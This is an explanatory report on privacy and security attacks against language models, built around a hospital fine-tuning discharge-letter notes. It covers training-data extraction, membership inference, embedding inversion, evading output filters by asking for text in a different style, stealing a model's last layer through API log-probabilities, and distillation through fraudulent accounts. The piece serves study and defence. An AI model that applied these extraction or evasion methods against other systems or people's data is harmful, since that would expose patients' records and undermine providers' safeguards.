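Suppose the hospital suspects that its model has memorised a particular note. It scores the note along with 999 similar notes written after training. If none of the 999 scores as high, the p-value is 1 in 1,000, which means that a note the model had never seen would score this well only 0.1% of the time. The test is fair only if the notes are comparable, since newer notes that follow a different template could score lower for that reason alone. Even if the note doesn't score higher than the others, the model may have memorised it in a form that this method doesn't detect.

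Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues also found that models memorise much more than anyone could practically extract. They compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1, with a later book by the same author. By this comparison, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama had memorised 68.5% of the older book. But an attacker who made 100,000 attempts at each passage could expect to recover only 12.3% of the book exactly. For some of the remaining passages, the model's probability of producing the text in a single attempt was about 10⁻²¹. That is far higher than chance would explain, but at 1,000 attempts a second, producing one such passage would take several times the age of the universe.

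The results of Ahmed and colleagues stand up well to this criticism. They counted only passages with at least 100 matching words, and they tested the models on a novel published in July 2025, after all four had finished training. None could continue it. One unseen book is a small comparison group, but a model could not plausibly guess thousands of consecutive words of Harry Potter. Guesswork is a bigger concern with personal data, where the secret may be a single name or date.

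### Names, health records and passwords

Models can reproduce personal data from the web text used in pretraining. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment with GPT-J-6B, an open model whose training data included emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. The researchers gave it a blank email header 5,000 times. On average, the replies contained 374 different email addresses that appeared in the Enron data.

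Checking the addresses against the training data removed those the model had made up, but did not rule out lucky guesses. Company email addresses often follow a pattern, such as first name, dot, surname. A model that has learned the pattern and some common names will sometimes produce a real address it has not memorised.

Commercial chatbots have leaked personal data too. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of training data, some of which contained real people's contact details. OpenAI has since replaced the model they attacked.

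Fine-tuned models are a greater concern for the hospital, because developers often train them on a small private dataset several times over. Li and colleagues' models, fine-tuned on 10,000 inpatient records, reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information, meaning identifying details covered by US health privacy law. The researchers also read 200 outputs and found 98 cases of other potentially sensitive information, such as diagnoses, treatments and family relationships. Removing names and numbers from the notes would have left these details in place.

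Some of the 3,192 items may have been guesses, since the start of a note can make a date or place predictable. But guessing would not easily explain another of Li and colleagues' results. Me-LLaMA, a medical model trained partly on a collection of intensive-care records called MIMIC-III, reproduced runs of at least 30 tokens from those records in 15.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for a Llama 2 model without the medical training.

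An attacker who already knows part of a record can often recover more. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) fine-tuned several models on 10,000 Enron emails, with five passes through the data. Llama 2 recovered 35.9% of the email addresses when given the text before the missing part. Diffusion language models, a newer design that fills in blanks anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right, leaked less when given only the preceding text. But one of them recovered 40.5% of the addresses when given the emails with only the addresses blacked out.

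Organisations sometimes release redacted documents, for example under a court order. If the hospital fine-tuned such a model on the original notes and later published redacted copies, someone might use the model to help recover the redacted text.

Wang and Asokan cite three other studies that could not reliably recover personal details from BERT, an older and smaller type of language model, including versions fine-tuned on clinical text. There is little evidence on small private datasets. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) notes that most earlier work studied personal data from pretraining or from large public collections such as the Enron emails.

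Fine-tuning can also cause a model to reveal personal data it learned earlier. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which access to a fine-tuning API increased the leakage of details memorised during pretraining. A supplier that lets customers fine-tune its model may therefore give them access to data that the original model would rarely reveal.

There is less evidence about passwords and other credentials. In 2023 Yizhan Huang and colleagues tested two code-completion tools. Many of the access keys they suggested had the right format but matched nothing the researchers could find. Some matched keys that programmers had left in public code, and two of those still worked. Such a match is good evidence of memorisation because nobody could guess a long random key.

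### Membership inference

Sometimes an attacker only needs to learn that a record was in the training data. Reza Shokri and colleagues introduced this attack, known as membership inference, against machine-learning models in 2017, and one of their test models was trained on hospital discharge records.

Researchers study the attack as a guessing game. A referee tosses a coin and picks an example from the training data if it lands heads, or a similar unseen example if it lands tails. The attacker sees the example, queries the model and guesses whether the example came from the training data. Researchers often measure the attacker's success by AUROC, the probability that the attacker gives a random training example a higher score than a random unseen one.

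The simplest attack measures the model's error on the example, because models tend to make smaller errors on text they have seen. But some text is easy for any model to predict. A stronger attack deals with this by training many reference models, about half of them with the example and half without, and calculating

score = likelihood of the observed error if the example was in the training data ÷ likelihood if it was not

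A score well above 1 suggests that the example was in the training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues ran this attack on language models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, using 128 reference models for each (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). When they trained the models in a typical way, with one pass through a large dataset, the AUROC stayed below 0.7. For the largest model it was 0.553, barely better than chance.

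Some earlier studies had reported an AUROC of about 0.8 on large language models, but many of them used older text as the training examples and text written after training ended as the unseen ones. An attack could do well in such a test by using recent names and events as clues, without detecting membership. When researchers drew both groups from the same source, the attacks often did little better than guessing.

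An attack can score well on average and still be unreliable for identifying one person. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 examples that their attack rated most likely to be one model's training data, and 713 of them were. But half of the test examples were training data, so random guessing would have found about 500. Suppose only 1 in 100 candidates had been in the data, as might happen if someone checked a list of local residents against a model trained at an HIV clinic. If the attack picked out people in the data and people outside it at the same rates as in the test, only about 2.4% of those it picked would have been patients there.

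An attacker may also be unable to extract an example they can detect. They would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of the 713 correctly identified examples.

The attack works better when a model sees the same examples repeatedly. Hayes and colleagues trained one model on a whole dataset once and another on half of it twice, so that both processed the same amount of text. The attack's AUROC was 0.620 on the first model and 0.744 on the second. On a different model, the AUROC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Examples the model saw late in training also tended to be easier to identify.

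Fine-tuning on a small dataset creates these conditions. The hospital might train on its 10,000 notes several times, and they would be the last thing the model learned from. Training reference models also takes far less compute at this scale. If the hospital started from a public model, an attacker may not need to train any, because the original can serve as the reference. An unusually large drop in error on a note from the original model to the fine-tuned one suggests that the note was in the fine-tuning data. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) uses this approach to study a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 3,000 reports of drug side effects.

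Wenjie Fu and colleagues reported an AUROC of about 0.9 on fine-tuned models in 2024. They had the target model write text similar to its own training data, then trained a better reference model on that text. Such attacks usually need the probability the model gives each token. They are harder if the hospital's API returns only finished letters, or if the attacker doesn't have the exact text of the note.

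### Model inversion

Model inversion began with much simpler models. In 2014 Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues studied a formula that recommended doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, from a patient's age, medical history and genes. An attacker who knew a patient's dose and basic details could work backwards to guess the patient's genetic markers more accurately than by chance.

It is debatable whether this was a leak of training data. Genes affect how much warfarin a person needs, so an accurate formula would allow similar guesses about the genes of patients whose records its makers never used. The attack can still harm someone's privacy, but leaving that person out of the training data would do little to prevent that harm.

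In 2015 Fredrikson and colleagues attacked a face-recognition model that took a photograph and gave a confidence score for each of 40 people. The attacker started with a name and repeatedly adjusted an image to raise that person's score. This produced a blurry but recognisable face, which the best human judges could use to pick the right person from a line-up about 95% of the time.

The attack worked well partly because all the training pictures for each of the model's possible answers showed one person's face. If an answer covers many people, the attacker tends to get something like an average. Inverting a model that sorts X-rays into "pneumonia" and "healthy" might produce a typical image of pneumonia, but not a particular patient's X-ray.

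For the same reason, the original attack does not transfer easily to language models. A language model gives probabilities for the next token, and no token stands for one patient. Attacks that do recover personal records from these models mostly rely on memorised text, so they are training-data extraction in the stricter sense. IBM's $6 million figure for model inversion covers both kinds of attack.

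Image generators can also reveal particular training examples. Wang and Asokan cite work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues in which Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from descriptions, reproduced individual training images. When the researchers covered part of an image, the model filled it in more faithfully if the original was in its training data.

A related attack on current systems reconstructs stored documents from their embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to search documents by meaning. In 2023 John Morris and colleagues showed that someone who has the embeddings, and can query the program that made them, can often recover the text. They reconstructed 92% of 32-token passages exactly and recovered patients' full names from clinical notes. The attack can work even on documents that were never in any model's training data. If a hospital lets its model look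 up old notes, for example, an intruder who copies only the embeddings may be able to read much of what the notes contain.

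## How can leakage of training data be limited?

Developers can reduce leakage cheaply by leaving out data they don't need, removing duplicates and rewriting distinctive details, but these measures don't guarantee a limit on leakage. Differential privacy provides that guarantee, though it makes models less accurate and may protect each passage of text rather than each person. Removing data from a model after training is still unreliable.

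### Collecting less and removing identifiers

A model can't memorise a record that was never in its training data. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) argues that developers should never train on bank passwords or medical records. The hospital can't follow that advice completely, because it wants its model to learn from patient notes. It can still leave out phone numbers, insurance details and any notes that don't help with writing discharge letters.

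Hospitals also use software that replaces names, addresses and other identifiers with placeholders. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, tested how much this helps. They generated 5,000 fictional patient records and added 100 more, each containing an invented drug name that appeared in no other patient's record. They then fine-tuned two open models, with about 4 billion and 20 billion weights, and measured how readily each model produced the invented names.

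Removing identifiers gave little protection. Models trained on the stripped records leaked the drug names about as much as models trained on the originals, because the software looks for names and addresses, not drugs. This made the test demanding, but a rare drug or diagnosis can be what a patient wants to hide, and it may identify them to someone who knows them.

A more successful method was to have a language model rewrite each record and replace rare details with plausible fictional ones. This greatly reduced leakage, even for records that appeared 64 times in the training data, and harmed the trained model's abilities less than differential privacy did.

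The rewriting makes some of the records false. In one example from the paper, it replaced the invented drug with imatinib, a leukaemia treatment, in the record of a patient who had only high blood pressure and tooth decay. A model trained on many such records might learn wrong links between drugs and diseases. The hospital would also need a rewriting model that it could trust with the original notes.

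### Removing duplicates

Removing repeated text is unusually effective because leakage rises much faster than the number of copies. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that models generated a passage that appeared 10 times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. *Merlin* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing exact repeats reduced word-for-word memorisation about tenfold.

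Slightly altered copies are harder to remove than exact ones. For *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers inserted ten versions of a passage into a model's training data, changing four tokens in each. Membership inference worked almost as well as with exact copies (an AUROC of 0.87 instead of 0.90). Software that looks for shared runs of 50 tokens would miss such copies if the changes were spread evenly.

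This matters for the hospital because doctors often write a note by editing a copy of the previous day's. Looser matching would catch these near-copies, but it might also discard a note in which only the dose had changed.

### Filtering outputs

An output filter compares a model's answers with an index of its training data and blocks long matches. This takes few resources and can prevent accidental leaks, but the memorised text stays in the model's weights.

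A filter that blocks every exact copy of training data may still let a user get the same information in a slightly different form. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) cites work by Daphne Ippolito and colleagues on such a filter, which they got around by asking for the text in a slightly different style.

Models often produce near-copies of training data even when nobody is trying to evade a filter. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested which Wikipedia passages could be extracted from OLMo 2. Only about 55% of the passages extractable with a few edits allowed were also extractable word for word, so a filter for exact matches would miss many of them. In some cases, a model had no chance of producing an exact copy under the test's settings but more than an 85% chance of producing a near-copy.

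The filter also works only on the hospital's own service, so it can't stop a stolen copy of the weights from leaking training data. If it blocks only text from the training data, an attacker can use a blocked answer to confirm that a record was in that data.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy uses randomness to limit what anyone can learn about a single record. *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, a blog post, explains the idea with a survey about illegal drug use. Each person secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

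A drug user answers "yes" 75% of the time and a non-user 25% of the time, so a "yes" doesn't prove that someone uses drugs. The researchers can still estimate how common drug use is. If 400 of 1,000 people answer "yes", about 250 of those answers came from the second toss. The other 150 came from about 500 people who told the truth, which suggests that 30% use drugs.

For a model, the random procedure is training, and its outcome is the finished set of weights. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

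Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

Including one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ (delta). A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. In the survey, the largest ratio is 75% ÷ 25% = 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ is zero.

The allowance δ must be very small, because a procedure that published each record in full with probability δ would still satisfy the definition. With 10,000 notes and a δ of 1 in 10,000, it would publish one note on average. Developers therefore usually choose a δ smaller than 1 divided by the number of records.

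When δ is zero, called pure differential privacy, ε limits how much an attacker can learn about whether a record was in the training data. If the attacker starts with some suspicion, expressed as odds, then

odds after seeing the model ≤ e^ε × odds before

An attacker who starts at 50% has odds of 1 to 1, so their certainty can rise to at most e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε). The table also shows the limit for an attacker who starts at 1%:

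| ε | Highest certainty, starting from 1% | Highest certainty, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 88% |
| 8 | 97% | 99.97% |

*How to DP-fy ML* (2023) calls the privacy guarantee strong when ε is at most 1 and reasonable when it is at most 10. As the table shows, an ε of 8 guarantees little on its own. Real attackers usually learn much less than the guarantee allows, because it also has to hold against someone who knows every other record in the dataset. The case for such a high ε therefore rests partly on experiments.

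Unlike an output filter, differential privacy applies to the weights themselves, so its guarantee still holds if someone steals them. It doesn't prevent inferences about a person that would be possible without their record, such as those from the warfarin formula.

### How private training works

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, introduced the version of private training that most language-model developers now use. Each step works as follows:

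1. The software picks a random batch of examples.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for each example and shrinks any that is longer than a cap, C.
3. It adds the capped gradients together, then adds random noise.
4. It divides the total by the batch size and uses the result to update the weights.
5. It adds the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

The update therefore uses

noisy gradient = (sum of capped gradients + noise) ÷ batch size

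The noise for each weight comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ × C, where the developer chooses σ (sigma). Because of the cap, one note can change the sum by at most C, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect.

The accounting matters because every training step reveals a little more. The simplest method is to add up the ε of each step, but this greatly overestimates the total. Abadi and colleagues give an example with 10,000 steps, a σ of 4, and a 1% chance of including each record in a batch. The best earlier theorem gave an ε of 9.34, while their improved proof gave 1.26 for the same training.

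Private training needs very large batches because noise on many weights adds up. The overall length of the noise in an update is roughly

σ × C × √(number of weights) ÷ batch size

Google trained VaultGemma, which has about 1 billion weights, with a σ of 0.614 and batches of about 518,000 examples. The noise in each update therefore had a length of about 0.04C. With the same σ and batches of 500, it would have been about 39C. The average of the capped gradients is at most C long, so the noise would have overwhelmed anything the model could learn from them.

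### What private training costs

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025 as the largest open language model trained with differential privacy from the start. No larger one seems to have followed. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) still uses VaultGemma as its example of a privately pretrained model.

VaultGemma has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about 1 in 10 billion. According to Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 specialised chips. The model processed about 53 trillion tokens in sequences of 1,024, or about 53,000 tokens per weight, compared with about 20 per weight in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments. Many ordinary small models also go far beyond 20, but in Google's announcement of the model, *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that private training favours a much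 smaller model and much larger batches than usual. Much of the computing that could have gone towards a larger model is used to reduce the effect of the noise.

Even so, VaultGemma performs far worse than Gemma 3, a Google model of similar size trained without differential privacy:

| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion weights) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
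| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google compares VaultGemma's usefulness with that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma also uses the older Gemma 2 design and training method.

Developers can also start with an ordinary model and use differential privacy only for fine-tuning. This takes less computation and has worked on larger models, including the 20-billion-weight model in Zhao and colleagues' study. It would suit the hospital, which mainly wants to protect its own notes, but it doesn't protect people whose data the base model has already memorised.

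Private fine-tuning can make models state more falsehoods. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They then asked it to write articles on some of the same topics and checked how many of its claims the originals supported:

| Training | AI topics | Science topics |
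|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Not private | 37.7% | 56.1% |

With an ε of 8, the model gained little or nothing from fine-tuning. The AI topics were a better test of new learning because most of the products they described did not exist when the base model was trained. Ramesh and colleagues mainly used another language model to judge the claims, but human raters found the same pattern.

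The privately trained models often had lower perplexity than the ordinary one, even though they were less accurate. If the hospital measured only perplexity, it could choose a model that wrote convincing letters with more false statements.

### One passage or one person?

A privacy guarantee means little unless the developer specifies what counts as one record, which for VaultGemma is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and McKenna explain that the model essentially cannot provide a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that appears in many. Google's data mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record under the guarantee.

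This helps to explain why two tests of VaultGemma produced apparently contradictory results. Google prompted the model with about a million random samples of its training data and detected no memorisation. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, chose about 15,000 passages that each appeared at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 and 10.7% for a 1-billion-weight Llama model.

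Google has not published VaultGemma's training data, so Diwan and colleagues could not confirm that it contained these passages. But the model once correctly produced the second half of a long random-looking code, which it is very unlikely to have guessed. The difference between the models only roughly measures the benefit of differential privacy, because Gemma 2 is twice VaultGemma's size, and larger models memorise more, while the Llama model learned from different data.

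At the hospital, the patients with the most notes, those with long or chronic illnesses, would get the weakest protection. If each note has an ε of 1, a patient with ten notes has an effective ε of up to 10. An attacker who was initially 50% certain that the patient was in the data could then become 99.995% certain, compared with 73% for a patient with one note.

The alternative is to treat all of a patient's notes as one record, which *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) calls user-level privacy. The hospital would probably have to limit how many notes each patient contributed, and would have fewer records to hide each one among. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) advise in *How to DP-fy Your Data* that private fine-tuning typically needs at least tens of thousands of records. The hospital's 10,000 notes barely meet that, and if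 they came from 2,500 patients, they would count as only 2,500 records, well short of what is needed.

It is also hard to decide whose information a text contains. For example, a mother's notes may mention her son's diagnosis. To protect each author in a set of emails, *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) excluded received and forwarded messages because these could involve several people.

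### Can a model forget?

Machine unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Fully retraining a large model takes a lot of computation, so in 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that needs less. It splits the data among separate models, so deleting one patient's note requires retraining only the model that used it. Like the voting defence against poisoning, which also splits the data, this method lowers accuracy.

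Most methods for large language models instead adjust the existing weights. One approach reverses the usual training rule for the unwanted examples:

new weights = old weights + step size × gradient

Developers can make a model less likely to produce unwanted text by training it further to increase its error on examples of that text. They usually train it on other data at the same time so that it doesn't get worse at everything. The information may still be in the model afterward.

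In a 2024 study, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tried to remove a set of facts from models using unlearning. They then fine-tuned the models on some of those facts and tested them on the rest, which could not be inferred from the first group. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. If unlearning had erased the facts, fine-tuning should not have brought them back.

Removed knowledge can also return by accident when developers round a model's weights, as they often do to make it smaller and cheaper to run. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found this in 2024 with unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have forgotten, but 83% after the researchers rounded each weight to one of 16 levels. These methods tend to change the weights only slightly, so rounding can erase the change. If unlearning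 moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, for example, both values can round to 0.5.

A failed attempt to extract a record is therefore weak evidence that it has gone.

*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports that even full retraining without some people's details can lead a model to memorise other people's. After honouring one patient's request, the hospital would need to test the new model for leaks of everyone else's details.

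### Does a model contain personal data?

Under European law, people can ask an organisation to delete their personal data, so it matters whether a model contains any. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models do not store personal data, because their weights contain only statistical relationships between fragments of text. On this view, people can exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs, but cannot demand changes to the model itself.

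The EDPB took a less permissive view in December 2024, saying that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model qualifies only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or obtaining that data through queries, is insignificant, considering every method that someone is reasonably likely to use. If a developer used personal data unlawfully, a regulator may order the developer to delete the data or even the model.

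The hospital would struggle to meet this test if its model reproduced identifying details, as Li and colleagues' fine-tuned models did. Differential privacy would provide useful evidence, but the EDPB set no value of ε that makes a model anonymous. In March 2025 NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

### Training without sharing the raw data

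Federated learning lets several hospitals train a model together without pooling their notes. Each hospital trains a copy on its own computers and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server, which averages them. Researchers have reconstructed training examples from such updates, but hospitals can reduce that risk by using encryption that reveals only the combined update, or by adding noise for differential privacy.

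Confidential computing protects data while a cloud provider's computers process it. The processor keeps the data and the model in an isolated area of memory that the provider's staff and other programs cannot normally read. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data that stays encrypted, but it is still far too slow for training large language models.

Federated learning and confidential computing protect the notes during training, but neither stops the finished model from leaking them. A model trained in an isolated processor can still memorise a patient's address and reveal it to anyone who sends the right query.

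## How can a model be copied by querying it?

A customer who can query a simple model can sometimes calculate its exact weights. Nobody has publicly done this to a whole commercial language model, although researchers recovered one layer of some OpenAI models in 2024. Competitors can instead copy a language model's abilities by training their own model on its answers. US companies and agencies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a huge scale, but researchers disagree about how much it has helped those developers.

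### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression is a simple type of model that often serves to estimate risks. It multiplies each feature of a patient by a weight, adds the results to a constant called the bias, and turns the total into a probability:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

Anyone who sees the probability can reverse this step:

total = ln(probability ÷ (1 − probability))

Suppose the hospital sells a model that estimates whether a patient will be readmitted. It uses two features, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. A customer sends three queries:

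| Over 75 | Carer at home | Model's answer | Total | What the customer learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | The bias is 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.731 | 1 | The weight for age is 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.119 | −2 | The weight for a carer is −2 |

The customer now has the whole model and can calculate its predictions without paying for another query. For example, the total for a patient over 75 with a carer is 1 − 2 = −1, which gives a probability of 0.269.

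A model with d features has d weights and one bias, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to copy it. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues tested this attack in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), using models they had trained themselves on Amazon's machine-learning service. They copied one model with 650 queries in 70 seconds and another with 1,485 queries in about two and a half minutes. Google's minimum price for such a service was then $0.50 per 1,000 queries, so 1,485 queries would have cost about 74 cents there.

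An attacker can copy a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, without solving equations. The confidence score often differs from one path through the tree to another, so the attacker can use it to recognise each path and work out which questions lead to it. Tramèr and colleagues copied two trees on another service, BigML, with 1,150 and 4,013 queries.

The hospital can make its model harder to copy by returning only "high risk" or "low risk", without a probability. The attacker must then search for the points at which the answer changes. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues still copied several types of model almost perfectly, but needed up to 100 times as many queries. The mathematics has not changed since then, so the hospital should still expect that a determined customer could copy a simple risk score.

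### Recovering the last layer of a language model

The same approach fails on a whole language model. Its billions of weights interact through many layers, so the equations are no longer simple. An attacker also can't adjust the input by tiny amounts to see how the output responds, because the input is made of words.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, aimed only at the last layer. Before choosing a token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, its hidden state. The last layer multiplies this list by a table of weights, W, to give every token in the vocabulary a score:

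scores = W × hidden state

The attack is possible because the hidden state is much shorter than the list of scores. One version of the open model Llama, for example, has a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

If a model has a hidden state of two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens, each answer consists of three scores, which mark a point in three-dimensional space. Since only two numbers can vary, all the points lie on a plane, and an attacker who notices this knows the hidden state has length two. The same method works on larger models. When Carlini and colleagues queried an open model called Pythia, the number of independent directions in its answers stopped growing at about 2,048, the true length of its hidden state.

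The plane's position also reveals W, except for a choice of coordinates. Mixing the columns of W in a reversible way and adjusting the hidden state to compensate would leave the scores unchanged, so no query could distinguish the two versions.

Commercial APIs did not show customers all the scores. OpenAI's returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers boost the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers boosted four tokens at a time into the top five and compared each with the token that normally came first:

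difference in scores = difference in log-probabilities − boost

Suppose a token with a boost of 10 has a log-probability of −0.05, and the normal favourite has one of −3.05. The difference is 3, so without the boost the token's score would be 7 below the favourite's. At four tokens per query, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries for a single prompt, and the attack needs many prompts. It was still cheap for smaller models:

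| OpenAI model | Length of hidden state | Cost to find the length | Cost to recover the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission for the experiment and confirmed the results. The researchers recovered the layer only for the two oldest models and then deleted the data.

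The stolen layer was of little use by itself. In the Llama model above, it would hold about 131 million of roughly 7 billion weights, or 2%. The length of the hidden state gives a clue to a model's total size, which companies often keep secret, but Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Providers had several options, but each took something away from customers. Removing the boosts would stop the attack, but developers use them to control a model's output. Forbidding customers to combine boosts with log-probabilities would make the attack about ten times as expensive without preventing it. Adding random noise to the scores would make them less useful to everyone.

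Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond one layer. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) examines the layer beneath in terms of differential geometry, but acknowledges that standard mathematical tools could yield the same results.

### What distillation copies

Carlini and colleagues distinguish between copying a model's behaviour on every input, including its mistakes, and building a model that performs equally well on some set of tasks. A competitor usually needs only the second, which distillation can produce.

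A rival of the hospital could distil its discharge-letter model in four steps:

1. Write 20,000 fictional patient notes.
2. Send them to the hospital's API and save the letters that come back.
3. Discard letters that are incomplete or wrong.
4. Fine-tune an open model on the remaining pairs of notes and letters.

The rival's model would learn to write similar letters and might pick up the hospital's habits and errors. Its weights would be different, and its size and design could be too. It would not contain the hospital's patient records unless some of the letters had repeated memorised passages.

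The term "distillation" once had a narrower meaning. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described training a small model to match all the probabilities a larger one assigns to the possible answers. If the larger model gives pneumonia 70%, bronchitis 25% and asthma 5%, the smaller one learns more than it would from the answer "pneumonia" alone. Nathan Lambert, who builds open language models at the research institute Ai2, points out in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, that commercial APIs do not reveal enough for this. Developers now mostly train on the text of the answers. They also use a stronger model to grade a weaker one's work or to invent practice tasks.

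Distillation may not copy a model's safeguards. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the refusals that stop people from using the original to develop weapons or attack computers. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a legal analysis, lists whether safeguards carry over among the questions that still need research.

### Why answers with reasoning are worth more

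Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text is valuable to a competitor training a student model, because a language model learns from every token. The bare answer to a maths problem, such as 42, gives the student very little to imitate. A worked solution may contain hundreds of tokens, which show how to set up the problem, check a result and abandon a method that isn't working.

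Most companies therefore hide the reasoning or show customers only a summary. Lambert suspects that Google began hiding Gemini's reasoning because it feared distillation. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he writes that data without the reasoning would be very hard to train on.

DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose exposed database Wiz found, has shown how well training on reasoning can work. It used its own reasoning model, R1, to train smaller versions of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores:

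| Model | Weights used per token | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (school competition problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

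The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH but less than half of its scores on the other two tests. Distillation can transfer a narrow skill to a small model more easily than a broad set of abilities.

### When distillation is ordinary practice

Many companies distil other developers' models as well as their own. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert describes Nvidia's recent Nemotron models as largely distilled from Chinese open models, and Ai2's Olmo models as distilled from a mix of open and closed ones. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when a lawyer asked him in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

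Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic generally forbid customers from using a model's outputs to build a competing one, but for years they rarely enforced the rule. Lambert therefore objects to the term "distillation attack". He accepts that some Chinese companies have gained access to models' hidden reasoning or disguised their identity, and would call that "jailbreaking" or "abuse". He worries that a hostile label for the training method itself could lead to laws that harm academics and small companies.

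### The campaigns that US companies reported in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 (less than 1% of the total) to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

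Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies got access through resellers that ran large networks of accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. One network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

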